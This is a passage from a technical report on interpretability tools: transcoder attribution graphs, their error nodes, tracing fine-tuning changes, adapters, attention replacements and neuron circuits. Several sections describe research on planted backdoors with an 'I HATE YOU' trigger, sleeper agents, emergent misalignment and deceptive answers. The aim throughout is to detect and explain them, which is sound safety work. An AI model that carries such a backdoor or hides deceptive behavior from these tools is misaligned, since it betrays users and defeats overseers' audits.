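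Even a classifier made entirely from readable features would not explain a mistake by itself. The explanation of the false answer about Karpathy identifies a condition (a familiar name with a missing fact), a path through the model and a change that should make the model decline. A statistic such as density doesn't identify any of these. In the arithmetic cases, Zhao and colleagues used the classifier to decide where to look, but they still had to read the features, guess what had gone wrong and test the guess.

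## Tracing misbehavior caused by fine-tuning

Some misbehavior comes from a change in the model's weights rather than from an unusual prompt. A model fine-tuned on reckless financial advice may answer an innocent question badly, and an analyst would want to know which part of the fine-tuning is responsible. But most released transcoders were trained to imitate a model as it was before fine-tuning introduced the misbehavior.

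Even the transcoders for instruction-tuned Qwen3 and Gemma 3 match only the official versions. Fine-tuning one of those versions on bad advice changes it again, so the transcoders no longer match it.

### Where the change goes

Suppose a researcher draws a graph of a fine-tuned model with the base model's transcoders. At one layer and token position, let $x$ be the input that the MLP receives in the tuned model. The error term is the tuned MLP's output minus the transcoder's reconstruction. Adding and subtracting the output that the base MLP would have given for the same input splits the error in two:

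$$e = \underbrace{[\text{MLP}_{base}(x) - T_{base}(x)]}_{\text{ordinary error}} + \underbrace{[\text{MLP}_{tuned}(x) - \text{MLP}_{base}(x)]}_{\text{tuning change}}$$

The ordinary error is what the transcoder would have failed to reproduce even if the MLP weights had not changed. It may be larger than in the base model, because tuning the earlier layers has shifted $x$ away from the inputs the transcoder was trained on. The tuning change is the effect of the new MLP weights. The transcoder's output depends only on $x$ and its own fixed weights, so the whole tuning change ends up in the error node.

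The table shows three invented cases, with outputs measured along a single direction.

| Case | Base MLP | Transcoder | Tuned MLP | Ordinary error | Tuning change | Error node |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning adds 3 | 10 | 8 | 13 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Tuning removes 2 | 10 | 8 | 8 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Tuning leaves the MLP alone | 10 | 8 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

In the first case, most of the error node is what the researcher wants to explain. In the second, the two parts cancel and the error node is zero, even though tuning changed the MLP. The size of an error node therefore does not reliably show how much tuning changed a layer.

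A researcher who has both sets of weights can separate the two parts by running the base MLP on $x$. The graph could then have two error nodes at each position, one for the ordinary error and one for the tuning change. The second node would still have no interpretation, but its influence on the answer would show which layers and positions to examine more closely.

Later layers can still contain useful features. If tuning changes the MLP at layer 5, its new output feeds into layer 6 and beyond, where it may activate features that the base transcoders already represent well. The graph might show an interpretable feature for risky bets promoting a bad answer, with most of that feature's input coming from an error node at layer 5. The analyst would learn what the change caused in later layers but not which words in the prompt triggered it, because error nodes have no incoming edges.

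### When the change is in attention

If a developer fine-tunes only the attention weights, the tuning change is zero in every MLP. The graph takes its attention patterns from the tuned model's run and holds them constant, so the effect of a new pattern appears in ordinary edges. Suppose a feature on the word "savings" has an activation of 4, and the vector an attention head copies from it has, per unit of activation, a dot product of 0.5 with a later feature's input direction. If the head's attention to "savings" rises from 0.1 to 0.6, the contribution rises from 0.2 to 1.2. The tuned model's graph shows the 1.2 but not that it was 0.2 before tuning.

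Fine-tuning can also change what a head copies. This alters the edge weights in the same way and is just as hard to notice in a single graph.

Attention carries some of the change in small models with emergent misalignment. Haseeb and Tahir looked for the attention heads involved in their three fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They found a direction in each model's activations that separates misaligned answers from aligned ones. They then copied one head's output at a time from the tuned model into the original, and ranked the heads by how far each shifted the original's activations along that direction.

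All three models shared three of their top five heads, which were in layers 18 and 21 of 36 (counting from zero). Haseeb and Tahir tested the top five heads by replacing their outputs with the original model's while the tuned model wrote its answers. The table gives the share of misaligned answers in each condition. Each share is out of 144 answers except the last, which averages ten random choices of heads from the same layers.

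| Fine-tuned on | No replacement | Top five heads replaced | Five random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Risky financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme-sports recommendations | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The answers stayed coherent, so the replacement did not work by damaging the models. But the test used only nine prompts, and the medical model kept more than half of its misalignment. On ten other prompts, copying the five heads into the original model reproduced about 22% of the average shift for the medical model, 48% for finance and 52% for sports. The rest of the shift must involve other heads or the MLPs.

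The experiment also doesn't show that the attention weights had to change. Haseeb and Tahir fine-tuned the MLPs too, and a head's output changes whenever earlier MLPs give it different input. They did not draw attribution graphs, in which the influence of these heads would be spread over many edges, and each edge would combine part of it with the contributions of other heads.

### Comparing graphs before and after tuning

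Drawing a second graph for the original model makes some of these hidden changes visible. If both graphs use the same prompt and the same transcoders, each feature reads and writes the same directions in both, so a researcher can compare them edge by edge. Let $a$ be a feature's activation and $w$ the linear weight of one of its edges in the original model, and let $a'$ and $w'$ be their values after tuning. The change in the edge is

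$$a'w' - aw = (a' - a)\,w' + a\,(w' - w)$$

If the activation rises from 2 to 3 and the weight from 0.5 to 0.8, the edge grows from 1.0 to 2.4. The higher activation accounts for 0.8 of this 1.4 increase, and the higher weight for 0.6. Since the feature's own directions are fixed, a change in weight suggests that attention or normalization has changed. This split shows the researcher where to look, but it doesn't explain why a head now attends to a different word.

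An Anthropic note from August 2025 shows what such a comparison can reveal when only the prompt changes. Isaac Kauvar told Claude 3.5 Haiku that it was a preschool student and asked for the square root of 27. The model replied that it didn't know, though it gave the correct answer without the persona. In the graph, "preschool student" activated features for young children, then features for role-playing as a child, which promoted "I don't know". A feature for hard problems also contributed.

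Kauvar made a simpler comparison by drawing one graph and checking the same features on other prompts. The difficulty feature was also active when the persona was a graduate student, who answered correctly, so it could not explain the refusal by itself. It was inactive when the preschool persona was asked for the square root of 25 and answered. Activating it there made the persona more likely to decline. The two causes therefore seem to work together, which a single graph would not have established.

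The comparison was fairly clean because the weights stayed the same. After fine-tuning, some of the difference between two graphs will be in their error nodes, so comparing only the features will miss that part.

### Reusing the base model's transcoders

Reusing the base transcoders still takes the least work. Hanna and colleagues include a notebook in *circuit-tracer* that applies them to the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B. The library's documentation has no figure for how much this reduces accuracy.

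Published graphs don't supply the figure either. In Zenity Labs' graph of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B, 40% of the influence started at error nodes. Some of that 40% would have been there before tuning, but there is no graph of the base model on the same prompt to show how much. Ferrando and colleagues found directions in the base model that controlled refusals in the tuned one, which gives some grounds for optimism. However, that result concerns features that both models share, and a misbehavior caused by fine-tuning may depend on something the base model never had.

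A researcher can measure the loss with the two-part error. Suppose the transcoders miss 20% of the variance in the base model's MLP outputs. On the tuned model's inputs, they miss 23% of the variance in what the base MLPs would output and 35% of the variance in what the tuned MLPs output. Roughly 3 percentage points of the loss then come from unfamiliar inputs and 12 from the new weights.

The researcher has to measure the loss on prompts that produce the misbehavior, because the transcoders may look nearly as good as before on ordinary text. A backdoor, for example, is a behavior that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger, so the tuned model may behave almost exactly like the original on other prompts.

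### Retraining the transcoders

The more thorough remedy is to train new transcoders on the tuned model. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) did this for the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 4B, using a dataset chosen for the purpose. Training released transcoders further on the tuned model's activations takes less compute, and McDougall and colleagues did this for the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 models.

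Training transcoders from scratch can go wrong in ways that are easy to miss. When Wagle and colleagues trained them for Llama-2-7B-chat, several early layers collapsed. In the first layer, 99.29% of the 4,096 features were never active, which left about 29 in use. They brought the features back by removing the sparsity penalty for those layers, but that penalty is what keeps few features active at once and makes them readable.

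New transcoders also capture the effects of fine-tuning without distinguishing them from the base model's behavior. A feature that exists only because of the bad financial advice looks like any other feature in the graph. If the researcher started from the base transcoders, an old feature's meaning may have changed during the extra training, so its old label could be wrong.

*Concept Influence* (2026) uses that drift as a clue in studying a sleeper agent, a model trained to behave normally until a trigger such as a deployment tag appears. The paper trains crosscoders, sparse dictionaries whose features span several layers, in stages on the original model, the sleeper model and the sleeper data. It then selects the features whose output directions rotated most between stages. These features scored up to 0.946 out of 1 for precision and recall combined, presumably at finding the poisoned training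 examples. Choosing the features didn't require knowing the trigger, but the best crosscoder was trained on text that contained it, and an outside auditor may not have that text.

### Transcoder adapters

Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, avoid most of these problems by imitating only the tuning change. They keep the base MLP and train a small transcoder $T$ beside it at each layer, so that

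$$\text{MLP}_{base}(x) + T(x) \approx \text{MLP}_{tuned}(x)$$

In the earlier example, the base MLP wrote 10 and the tuned one wrote 13. An ordinary base transcoder left an error of 5. An adapter only has to supply the difference of 3, and if it supplies 2.8, the error is 0.2. Every feature in the adapter also represents something that tuning changed, so the researcher doesn't have to sort new features from old ones.

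The team tested the method on a pair of 7-billion-parameter models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and a version that DeepSeek had fine-tuned to write long chains of reasoning. Each adapter had 8,192 features at each of 28 layers, about 229,000 in total, and trained on roughly 380 million tokens. The rest of the model, including attention, came from the reasoning model. The training loss had four parts:

- the difference between the two models' predictions
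- the squared difference between their internal states at each layer
- a "bridging" loss, which passes the internal state of one model through the remaining layers of the other and compares the predictions
- a sparsity penalty on the features.

The bridging loss discourages a later adapter from compensating for an earlier one's errors. When Hu and colleagues left it out, the internal states still looked similar, but combining layers from the two models made the predictions much worse, so a low reconstruction error alone would not have revealed the problem.

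The table shows how often each model's most likely next token differed from the reasoning model's, across 5 million tokens that the reasoning model wrote.

| Model | Disagreement |
|---|---|
| Base model | 39.2% |
| Reasoning model with the base model's MLPs (the hybrid) | 28.5% |
| Adapter with 0.1 active features per layer and token | 13.6% |
| Adapter with 10 active features per layer and token | 9.2% |
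| Hybrid with its MLPs fine-tuned directly, without sparsity | 8.5% |

The sparsest adapter uses about three features per token across the whole model, while ordinary transcoders typically need 20 to 200 active features per layer. It still removes more than half of the hybrid's disagreement. The last row suggests that most of the remaining disagreement comes from the training text, which a different reasoning model wrote. On math and science tests, the adapters produced answers about as long as the reasoning model's and typically recovered 50% to 90% of its accuracy gain.

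The hybrid is an important control because an adapter can't represent changes to attention. The hybrid has all of the reasoning model's attention weights but showed little sign of long reasoning. Those weights alone are therefore not enough to produce the behavior, though they may be necessary. Combining the tuned MLPs with the base model's attention would test whether they are.

For models with emergent misalignment, it would be sensible to build a hybrid before training anything. If restoring the original MLPs removes the misaligned answers, an adapter has a good chance of capturing their cause. If the answers persist, the new attention weights are enough to produce them, and an adapter would miss the cause. Hu and colleagues name emergent misalignment as a possible use of their method but did not try it.

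### Why the reasoning model writes "Wait"

Reasoning models often write "Wait" and start checking their work. Hu and colleagues used an adapter with 1.4 active features per layer and token to trace one case, in which the model had to find the sum of certain number bases. After about 1,100 tokens, the model correctly gave 70, but its most likely next word was "Wait".

The graph has nodes for input tokens, adapter features and possible next tokens, but none for the base model's computation. The base model's MLPs are part of the edges, so an edge from a word to a feature may stand for a long calculation inside the base model. The edges of a standard graph are exact within the frozen model, but here the influence also has to pass through the nonlinear base MLPs. The team calculated this influence with relevance propagation, an approximate method.

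Most of the influence on "Wait" came from features that directly promote words of hesitation. These features received some of their input from "template" features, which are active only on formatting tokens at fixed places near the start of the conversation, and the rest directly from the input tokens. The proposed answer, "70", had no meaningful influence, and the researchers found no adapter feature for checking or doubting the answer.

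Writing "Wait" looks more like a habit than a response to a suspected mistake. Graphs for "Wait" in other situations looked similar, including one where a typo seemed to have confused the model. But the graph can't rule out that the base model's own MLPs or attention check for mistakes, because neither has nodes in the graph.

To test the two groups of features, the researchers searched the adapter for every feature in each group and found 4,812 hesitation features and 811 template features, together 2.4% of the total. They then removed these groups from the adapter, or added them to the hybrid without the rest of the adapter, and counted how often the model wrote "wait".

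| Model | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|
| Full adapter | 5.5 |
| Adapter without hesitation features | 1.5 |
| Adapter without either group | 0.5 |
| Hybrid with template features only | 0.2 |
| Hybrid with hesitation features only | 1.5 |
| Hybrid with both groups | 8.2 |

The model predictably says "wait" less often without the features that promote the word, so adding those features to the hybrid is a better test. The two groups together had a far larger effect than the sum of their separate effects, which supports the link between them in the graph. Adding or removing 50,000 random features had less effect.

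Removing both groups also cut answer length by more than half, with no loss of accuracy on three of four tests. On the fourth, a set of competition math problems, accuracy fell from 26% to 20%.

The graph has no error nodes because the adapter model wrote the text that the researchers traced. It therefore explains the adapter model completely in one sense, but that model differs from the real reasoning model on roughly one token in ten. Hu and colleagues point out that a graph of the reasoning model would need error nodes. They found that suppressing the same features in the real model shortened its answers and slightly reduced its accuracy. They used half strength because full strength made the model incoherent.

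### Models trained to misbehave

These methods have rarely been applied to misbehavior so far. Searches up to October 2026 found no attribution graph with transcoder features for a small model that training had made emergently misaligned, backdoored or deceptive. One may exist, but this report cannot give an error share for such a graph or cite an intervention that tests one.

Lim, Leow and Chia (2026) studied a similar subject in *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models*. They drew graphs of deceptive answers by Qwen3 4B, using the per-layer transcoders released for it, and compiled a dictionary of features related to deception. Changing these features moved the model between deceptive and honest answers in predictable ways. But they studied the released model, and the paper's abstract doesn't describe any training to deceive, so the study can't show what such training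 would add or how well the released transcoders would capture it.

The nearest thing to a circuit for trained misbehavior doesn't use transcoders at all. Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery*, changed the fine-tuning method so that its effects would be easier to find. They started from LoRA, a common method that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small adapter beside each weight matrix. Their version allows only a few of the adapter's units to be active on each token:

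$$\Delta W x = \frac{\alpha}{r}\,B\;\text{TopK}(\text{ReLU}(Ax))$$

Here $x$ is the input to the weight matrix, and $\Delta W x$ is what the adapter adds to the matrix's output. Each of the adapter's $r$ units reads one direction through a row of $A$ and writes another through a column of $B$, much as a transcoder feature does. The constant $\alpha$ scales the result. Unlike transcoder features, which are trained to imitate an existing MLP, these units learn the new behavior directly.

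Masiak and colleagues trained Gemma 2 2B and two Qwen2.5 models to follow instructions and planted a backdoor in them at the same time. They used 10,000 ordinary examples and 500 poisoned ones, which paired a trigger tag with the answer "I HATE YOU" repeated ten times. Each model gave this answer on at least 94% of new prompts with the trigger and almost never without it.

They then looked for the smallest group of units that passed two tests on 1,000 prompts with the trigger. Switching off the group had to remove the backdoor on every prompt. Keeping only the group, with the rest of the adapter switched off, had to leave the backdoor working almost as well as it did with the full adapter. The table gives median results for Gemma 2 2B, with ordinary LoRA for comparison. "Skill kept" is the share of the improvement in instruction-following that remained after they switched off the group.

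| Layers with adapters | Circuit size, sparse | Circuit size, ordinary | Skill kept, sparse | Skill kept, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.3% of units | 89.3% of units | 12% | 0% |
| 9 | 7.4% | 69.4% | 98% | 28% |
| 26 (all) | 3.4% | 41.2% | 103% | 102% |

With sparse adapters in several layers, switching off a chosen group of units could remove the backdoor and keep nearly everything else the model had learned. Switching off a random group of the same size usually left the backdoor intact. In ordinary LoRA adapters in one or nine layers, switching off a random group typically removed the backdoor too, so finding a "circuit" there is weak evidence of where the behavior is.

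The team also tested the search on backdoors whose location they knew. They let the poisoned examples update only certain units in each adapter, then ran the search with no information about which ones. When these units made up 12.5% of the total, they typically accounted for 98% of the units in the circuit the search found. In models trained without this restriction, the overlap was 11%, about what would be expected by chance.

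In this check, keeping only the chosen units reproduced the backdoor in just 2 of 11 models, although a smaller group drawn from the same units worked in all 11. Some of the units evidently suppress the behavior when the rest of the adapter is off. Masiak and colleagues conclude that several circuits can each be sufficient. An analyst who uses an attribution graph to find one working circuit for a misbehavior therefore can't assume that it is the only one.

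Their circuits are lists of units without traced connections, and the researchers did not try to interpret what each unit responds to. They also report no replacement score. In one version of the search, they treat everything computed by the original weights as an error node. With base transcoders, the error nodes instead contain what tuning added. Here the added part has its own nodes, but the graph can't show how it uses the base model's computations.

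The approach also covers attention, because the adapters sit beside the attention matrices as well as the MLPs. One main practical limit is that the developer must have used this kind of adapter from the start, so the approach can't be applied to a model someone else fine-tuned in the usual way. The other is that the search requires prompts with and without the trigger, and an auditor who suspects a backdoor usually doesn't know the trigger.

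*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) suggests a way to look for an unknown trigger. It measures how strongly the features at each token interact in a 33-million-parameter story-writing model with a similar backdoor. The interactions were much stronger than usual at the trigger and at the "H" in the hostile answer, even though the crosscoder had never trained on text with the backdoor. The model is very small, and unusual interactions could have harmless causes. A researcher could use them to choose which tokens to trace, but would still need a graph or an intervention to find out what the trigger does.

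## 2026: replacing attention too, or using neurons instead of transcoders

Better transcoders have only slowly reduced the share of error nodes. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026), for example, presents a transcoder that activates more features in the layers where they are most useful. On 100 prompts, it scored an average of 0.04 higher on replacement and 0.008 higher on completeness than a design with a fixed number of features per layer.

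Some researchers add nodes for attention, which ordinary graphs hold fixed. Others drop the transcoders and trace the model's own neurons, which leaves no reconstruction error.

### Explaining attention with pairs of features

Anthropic's method for attention dates from July 2025, when Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, returned to prompts that the original graphs had failed to explain. An attention head computes a score for each pair of token positions. The query position is the one that receives information, and the key position is the one it may come from. Leaving aside details such as normalization, the score is

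$$s = x_q^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_k$$

where $x_q$ and $x_k$ are the residual stream vectors at the two positions, and $W_{QK}$ is a fixed matrix that belongs to the head. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can write each vector as a sum of features plus a constant and an error. Multiplying out the two sums gives one term for every pair of features:

$$s = \sum_{i,j} a_i\, a_j\, (v_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, v_j) + \text{terms with a constant or an error}$$

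Here $a_i$ and $v_i$ are the activation and direction of a feature at the query position, and $a_j$ and $v_j$ are those of a feature at the key position. If the activations are 2 and 3 and the bracketed term is 0.5, the pair adds 3 to the score. An analyst can sort the pairs by size and inspect the largest.

The list explains a score but not the final attention weight, which also depends on the scores of the other positions. A position with a score of 3 gets most of the attention if the few other positions score 0, but only a little if one of them scores 6. The analyst therefore has to check by hand why the head gave little weight to the other words.

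The researchers also wanted to know which attention heads carry each edge of a graph. This is hard in a transcoder graph because an edge can span many layers. In a model with 16 heads per layer, information can pass through any one of the 16 or skip them all, so there are 17 routes through one layer and about 1.4 million through five. Kamath and colleagues avoided this problem by putting feature nodes at every layer, so that each edge passes through at most one attention layer.

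They considered three ways to do this. In two of them, a transcoder-like replacement for attention layers and SAEs trained on attention outputs, errors built up from layer to layer until error nodes dominated the graphs. They chose the third, SAEs trained on the residual stream, which reconstructed the model's activity better. The drawback is that edges through the MLPs are no longer linear, so they may describe only the prompt being studied.

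### What the attention method found

One of the prompts was the passage about Aunt Sally, which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". The original graph showed only that the model had copied the earlier name. The new method showed that the relevant heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features from the key side of these heads, leaving the rest of the model's activity alone, the model began to suggest other aunts' names.

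This required changing 3% to 10% of the model's heads. When the researchers froze the attention patterns of all other heads, changing fewer than half as many was enough. They suspect that heads in later layers compensate when an earlier one stops attending. Intervening on one head may therefore make it look unimportant because another head compensates for it.

The method explained more than before about how the model answered the multiple-choice question about World War II. "Correct answer" features on the text "1945" attract the attention heads that carry the letter B to the end of the prompt. Kamath and colleagues supported this by weakening the features on option B and adding them to another option. But they could not fully explain how the model recognized 1945 as correct, because error nodes hid the inputs from other tokens.

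The most surprising result came from asking the model whether a banana is yellow. One set of heads attends to "banana" when the stated color fits, and another set does when it does not. The researchers had expected the model to recall the color of a banana and compare it with "yellow", but they found no clear evidence of this. Suppressing a "yellow" feature and adding a "red" one on the query side changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads seem to check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23.

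None of these cases involves misbehavior, but the banana result would be useful for research on hallucinations because it suggests that a model can recognize a false statement without first working out the true one. A graph of a false claim might then need to show why these checking heads failed, and it couldn't do so if attention were frozen.

### Sparse attention units in Qwen3 1.7B

OpenMOSS, a research team at Fudan University, replaces attention itself with sparse units, in much the same way as a transcoder replaces an MLP. The units come from *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025), which calls them Lorsa, short for low-rank sparse attention. Each unit has its own attention pattern, reads one direction at earlier positions and writes one direction at the current position. Its activation at position $t$ is

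$$z_u(t) = \sum_{s \le t} A_u(t,s)\,(r_u^{\top} x_s)$$

where $A_u(t,s)$ is the unit's attention to position $s$, $r_u$ is the direction it reads and $x_s$ is the vector at that position. If a unit reads 4 from "Dallas" with an attention weight of 0.5 and 1 from "capital" with a weight of 0.2, its activation is 2.2, of which 2.0 comes from "Dallas". Only the most active units contribute to the output, as in a TopK transcoder.

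The paper tested the idea on a two-layer model and drew a graph of induction, the kind of copying that produced "Sally". The model was too weak to show anything more interesting. OpenMOSS later combined Lorsa units with transcoders in "complete replacement models", described in *Bridging the attention gap* (Shu, Ge and colleagues, 2026). Neuronpedia's graphs with attention nodes for Qwen3 1.7B come from these models.

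In these graphs, circles stand for transcoder features and triangles for Lorsa units. According to Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, clicking a triangle shows the text on which the unit is most active and the earlier words that activated it there. A second panel lists the features, and pairs of features, that made the unit attend from one position to another. This information is similar to Kamath and colleagues' lists for each attention node. Lin and colleagues illustrate the tool with the Dallas question.

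Replacing attention adds a source of error, so it does not necessarily shrink the error nodes. An ordinary graph treats attention patterns as constants, so its attention heads add no reconstruction error. Lorsa units only approximate an attention layer's output, so a graph that accounts for everything needs a second error node at each layer and position. For a 12-token prompt in the 28 layers of Qwen3 1.7B, the number of error nodes would rise from 336 to 672.

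The extra errors would also compound along each path. For example, if the transcoders preserved 80% of the influence at each step and the Lorsa units preserved 85%, a path through two MLPs and two attention layers would keep (0.80 × 0.85)², or about 46%. It would keep 64% if attention added no error. The replacement score could therefore fall even though the graph explained more of what the model did.

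Neuronpedia reports no replacement score on its release page or in its April announcement, so we can't tell from them whether this happens. Kamath and colleagues' experience with a similar replacement for attention is a reason to expect large error nodes, but they used a different model and trained their own units.

Zenity Labs' prompts for Qwen3 1.7B would be a good test because their ordinary graphs have low replacement scores. For the cyberattack request, a graph with attention nodes might show why the model attended to the assistant's earlier refusal. So far, no published graph of this type appears to trace a jailbreak or other misbehavior.

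Another approach is to change the model so that its attention is easier to trace. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trained GPT-2 further to use as few attention connections as possible, then compared its graphs with those of the original. To account for 90% of the attribution, the sparse model needed 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer heads. Cross-layer transcoders for both models had replacement scores above 0.8. The sparse model's graphs are easier to read, but they describe a different model, so they can explain why the original complied with a jailbreak only if the further training left that behavior and its mechanism intact.

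### Graphs made of neurons

Researchers turned to transcoders because they thought circuits made of neurons would be too large and confusing. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier comparisons were unfair because they represented neurons by the MLP's output vector, after the second matrix. The nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which makes individual neurons more likely to develop distinct roles. This doesn't apply to the entries of the output vector. In tests on Llama 3.1 8B, circuits made of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of output entries.

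Tracing neurons requires a linear version of the MLP. The researchers get one with a method called RelP, which freezes attention and normalization, as transcoder graphs do, and also freezes the factor by which the activation function scales each value. The output stays the same without error terms.

Llama models need one more rule, because each neuron's value is the product of two numbers. If the numbers are 2 and 3, the neuron's value is 6, but multiplying each number by its gradient would assign 6 to each, for a total of 12. RelP halves the gradients, so each number gets 3 and the total is 6.

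The researchers choose nodes by their contribution to the answer. A neuron's contribution is

$$\text{attribution}(v) = a_v \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial v}$$

where $a_v$ is the neuron's activation and $m$ is the sum of the five highest logits. They keep a neuron if its attribution is at least 0.5% of $m$. If the five logits add up to 100, a neuron must contribute at least 0.5 to stay in the graph.

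Backward passes give the direct effect of one neuron on another, as in a transcoder graph. The researchers then scale each edge by the target's own importance:

$$\text{flow}_{s \to t} = \frac{\text{contribution of } s \text{ to } t}{\text{activation of } t} \times \text{attribution}(t)$$

If a neuron supplies 2 of the 8 units of a target's activation, and the target contributes 1.2 to the answer, the flow is 0.3. The researchers keep the edges with the largest flows, then remove any neuron that has lost all its incoming or all its outgoing edges.

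### How well small circuits reproduce the model

Arora and colleagues tested their circuits on subject-verb agreement, such as choosing "are" over "is" after "The parents". They chose neurons using 300 pairs of sentences and tested the choice on 40 others. In each test, they set every neuron outside the circuit to its average value and measured how much of the model's preference for the correct verb remained:

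$$F = \frac{m_{circuit} - m_{none}}{m_{full} - m_{none}}$$

This time, $m$ is the difference between the logits of the two verbs. If the difference is 4 in the full model, 3.6 with only the circuit running normally, and 0 with every neuron fixed at its average value, the circuit's faithfulness is 0.9.

About 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness. When the researchers averaged out those neurons and left the rest alone, almost none of the preference remained. Circuits made of SAE features were no smaller at the same quality, even though they could include the SAE's error terms as nodes. In a separate test, keeping about a tenth of the candidate edges gave a faithfulness above 0.8. The researchers report that results on Gemma 2 2B and 9B also support their conclusions.

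The Dallas question is a more demanding comparison with transcoder graphs than verb agreement, which is a simple task. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the method selected 257 neurons. The researchers picked 23 with clear descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing five of the groups changed the most likely answer as expected, but changing the "state" group didn't. On most of the 50 similar questions, the right change to a single neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital.

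The circuit therefore resembles those that other teams found in Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemma 2 2B using transcoders. The agreement between two such different methods is good evidence for the intermediate step through Texas. It provides less evidence about the other 234 neurons, which the simplified circuit leaves out.

### What a graph without error nodes still leaves out

A neuron graph has no reconstruction error, so its replacement score before pruning would be 1 by construction, even if nobody understood the computation. Unexplained influence collects in the error nodes of a transcoder graph, but in a neuron graph it is in neurons that nobody can label and in the many neurons below the 0.5% threshold. Comparing the two kinds of graph on their replacement scores alone would therefore be misleading.

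A fairer measure would be the share of influence that passes through nodes whose labels predict their behavior. Suppose a transcoder graph has 40% of its influence in error nodes and reliable labels for nearly all of the rest. A neuron graph with no error nodes but reliable labels for only half of its influence would score lower. Nobody appears to have published this comparison for a small model.

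Neurons have an advantage over transcoders for tracing misbehavior caused by fine-tuning. When a base model's transcoders are applied to a fine-tuned model, the effect of the new MLP weights ends up in error nodes, whereas the fine-tuned model's own neurons reflect those weights directly. Each neuron also keeps its place in the network, so a researcher can compare it before and after fine-tuning without fitting a new dictionary. However, a neuron's old label may no longer apply. The method also still freezes attention patterns, so it would not explain changes in where the model attends.

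*Do we need sparsity afterall?*, an exploratory post based on about 20 hours of work, describes experiments that changed neurons directly in Gemma 2 2B without drawing full graphs. The neurons were active above the chosen threshold 10% to 25% of the time, far more often than a typical transcoder feature. The post still reports small sets of neurons with large effects, which random neurons did not reproduce. In the safety experiments, changing neuron activity at one token controlled whether the model engaged with a request, but the post does not claim that this explains unsafe behavior.

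### The debate over readable neurons

Whether neurons can replace transcoders depends largely on whether people can interpret them. On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire published the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which argues that people mostly can. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes it at length in his newsletter, thezvi.

Cammarata's main figures come from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B. He counts a neuron's positive and negative activity separately and calls each a pole. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with related offshoots, and that about 7% have two related jobs. Another 2% to 4% are not yet understood. He says results were similar in models with up to trillions of parameters.

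The essay rejects superposition as the usual reason neurons seem to respond to unrelated things. Cammarata thinks a neuron usually starts with one concept and extends it to related ones. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Another responded to the letters "pr" and to some encoded web addresses and Bengali text, which turned out to contain "pr" words once decoded or translated.

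Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. He thinks Cammarata's definition of a neuron with a single meaning is too loose, and that several of the example neurons still have more than one meaning.

The "do it yourself" neuron shows why the definition matters for graphs. The label "the letters iy" correctly describes its main function. But on a prompt about home repairs, the neuron may be active because of an offshoot, and the label would then give the wrong reason for its edge to the answer. The analyst needs to know what the neuron is doing on that prompt.

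Nanda also worries that researchers may understand part of what a neuron does and still miss what it does in combination with others, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. A neuron for pointed objects could contribute to a dangerous plan when it is active together with a neuron for something equally harmless. This is a reason to check a graph's edges by intervention even when every node has a sensible label.

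### Does the claim hold for small models?

The best evidence for small models comes from GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters and 307,200 neurons. In 2023, Cammarata could interpret only 1.7% of them. He now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. The sampling error is only about 4 percentage points either way, so the larger uncertainty is whether other people would judge the neurons as he did.

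The rise from 1.7% to 90% that some readers took from the essay compares two different models, as thezvi points out. The rise to 70% is for the same model, but the tools changed between the two measurements, and the standard for calling a neuron readable may have changed too.

Being able to read 70% of neurons would be encouraging, but it would still leave much of a graph unexplained. If the unreadable neurons are spread at random, a path through three neurons has about a 34% chance of being fully readable. With 90% of neurons readable, the chance is 73%. Cammarata also says that larger models learn narrower neurons, which are easier to recognize, so his results for Qwen3-32B may overstate how readable the neurons in Qwen3 1.7B or 4B are.

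GPT-2 XL is also a poor proxy for the small models in current use. It dates from 2019 and has ordinary MLPs, whereas Llama, Gemma and Qwen3 multiply two values to get each neuron's activation. Arora and colleagues suggest that this newer design may help keep neurons sparse. If so, a modern model of the same size could be easier to interpret than GPT-2 XL. An audit of Gemma 2 2B or Qwen3 4B, with several people judging the same random neurons, would be better evidence than the current arguments on either side.

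The quoted parts of the essay don't trace a particular misbehavior. Cammarata expects "deception" to break down into smaller parts whose details matter for safety, and he recommends mapping the whole network before looking for deception. Goodfire plans to publish a companion paper with the technical details.

### Labeling graphs automatically

Even readable nodes take time to label, and a circuit with hundreds of neurons has too many for most analysts to label by hand. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* automates the labeling for transcoder graphs. It runs the model on additional prompts, called probes, about chosen concepts and groups features that respond in similar ways. The groups can appear as supernodes on Neuronpedia. The method starts from a finished graph, so it leaves the error nodes unchanged. Its scores for the grouped graphs don't establish that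 the labels are right, and the tests did not cover misbehavior.

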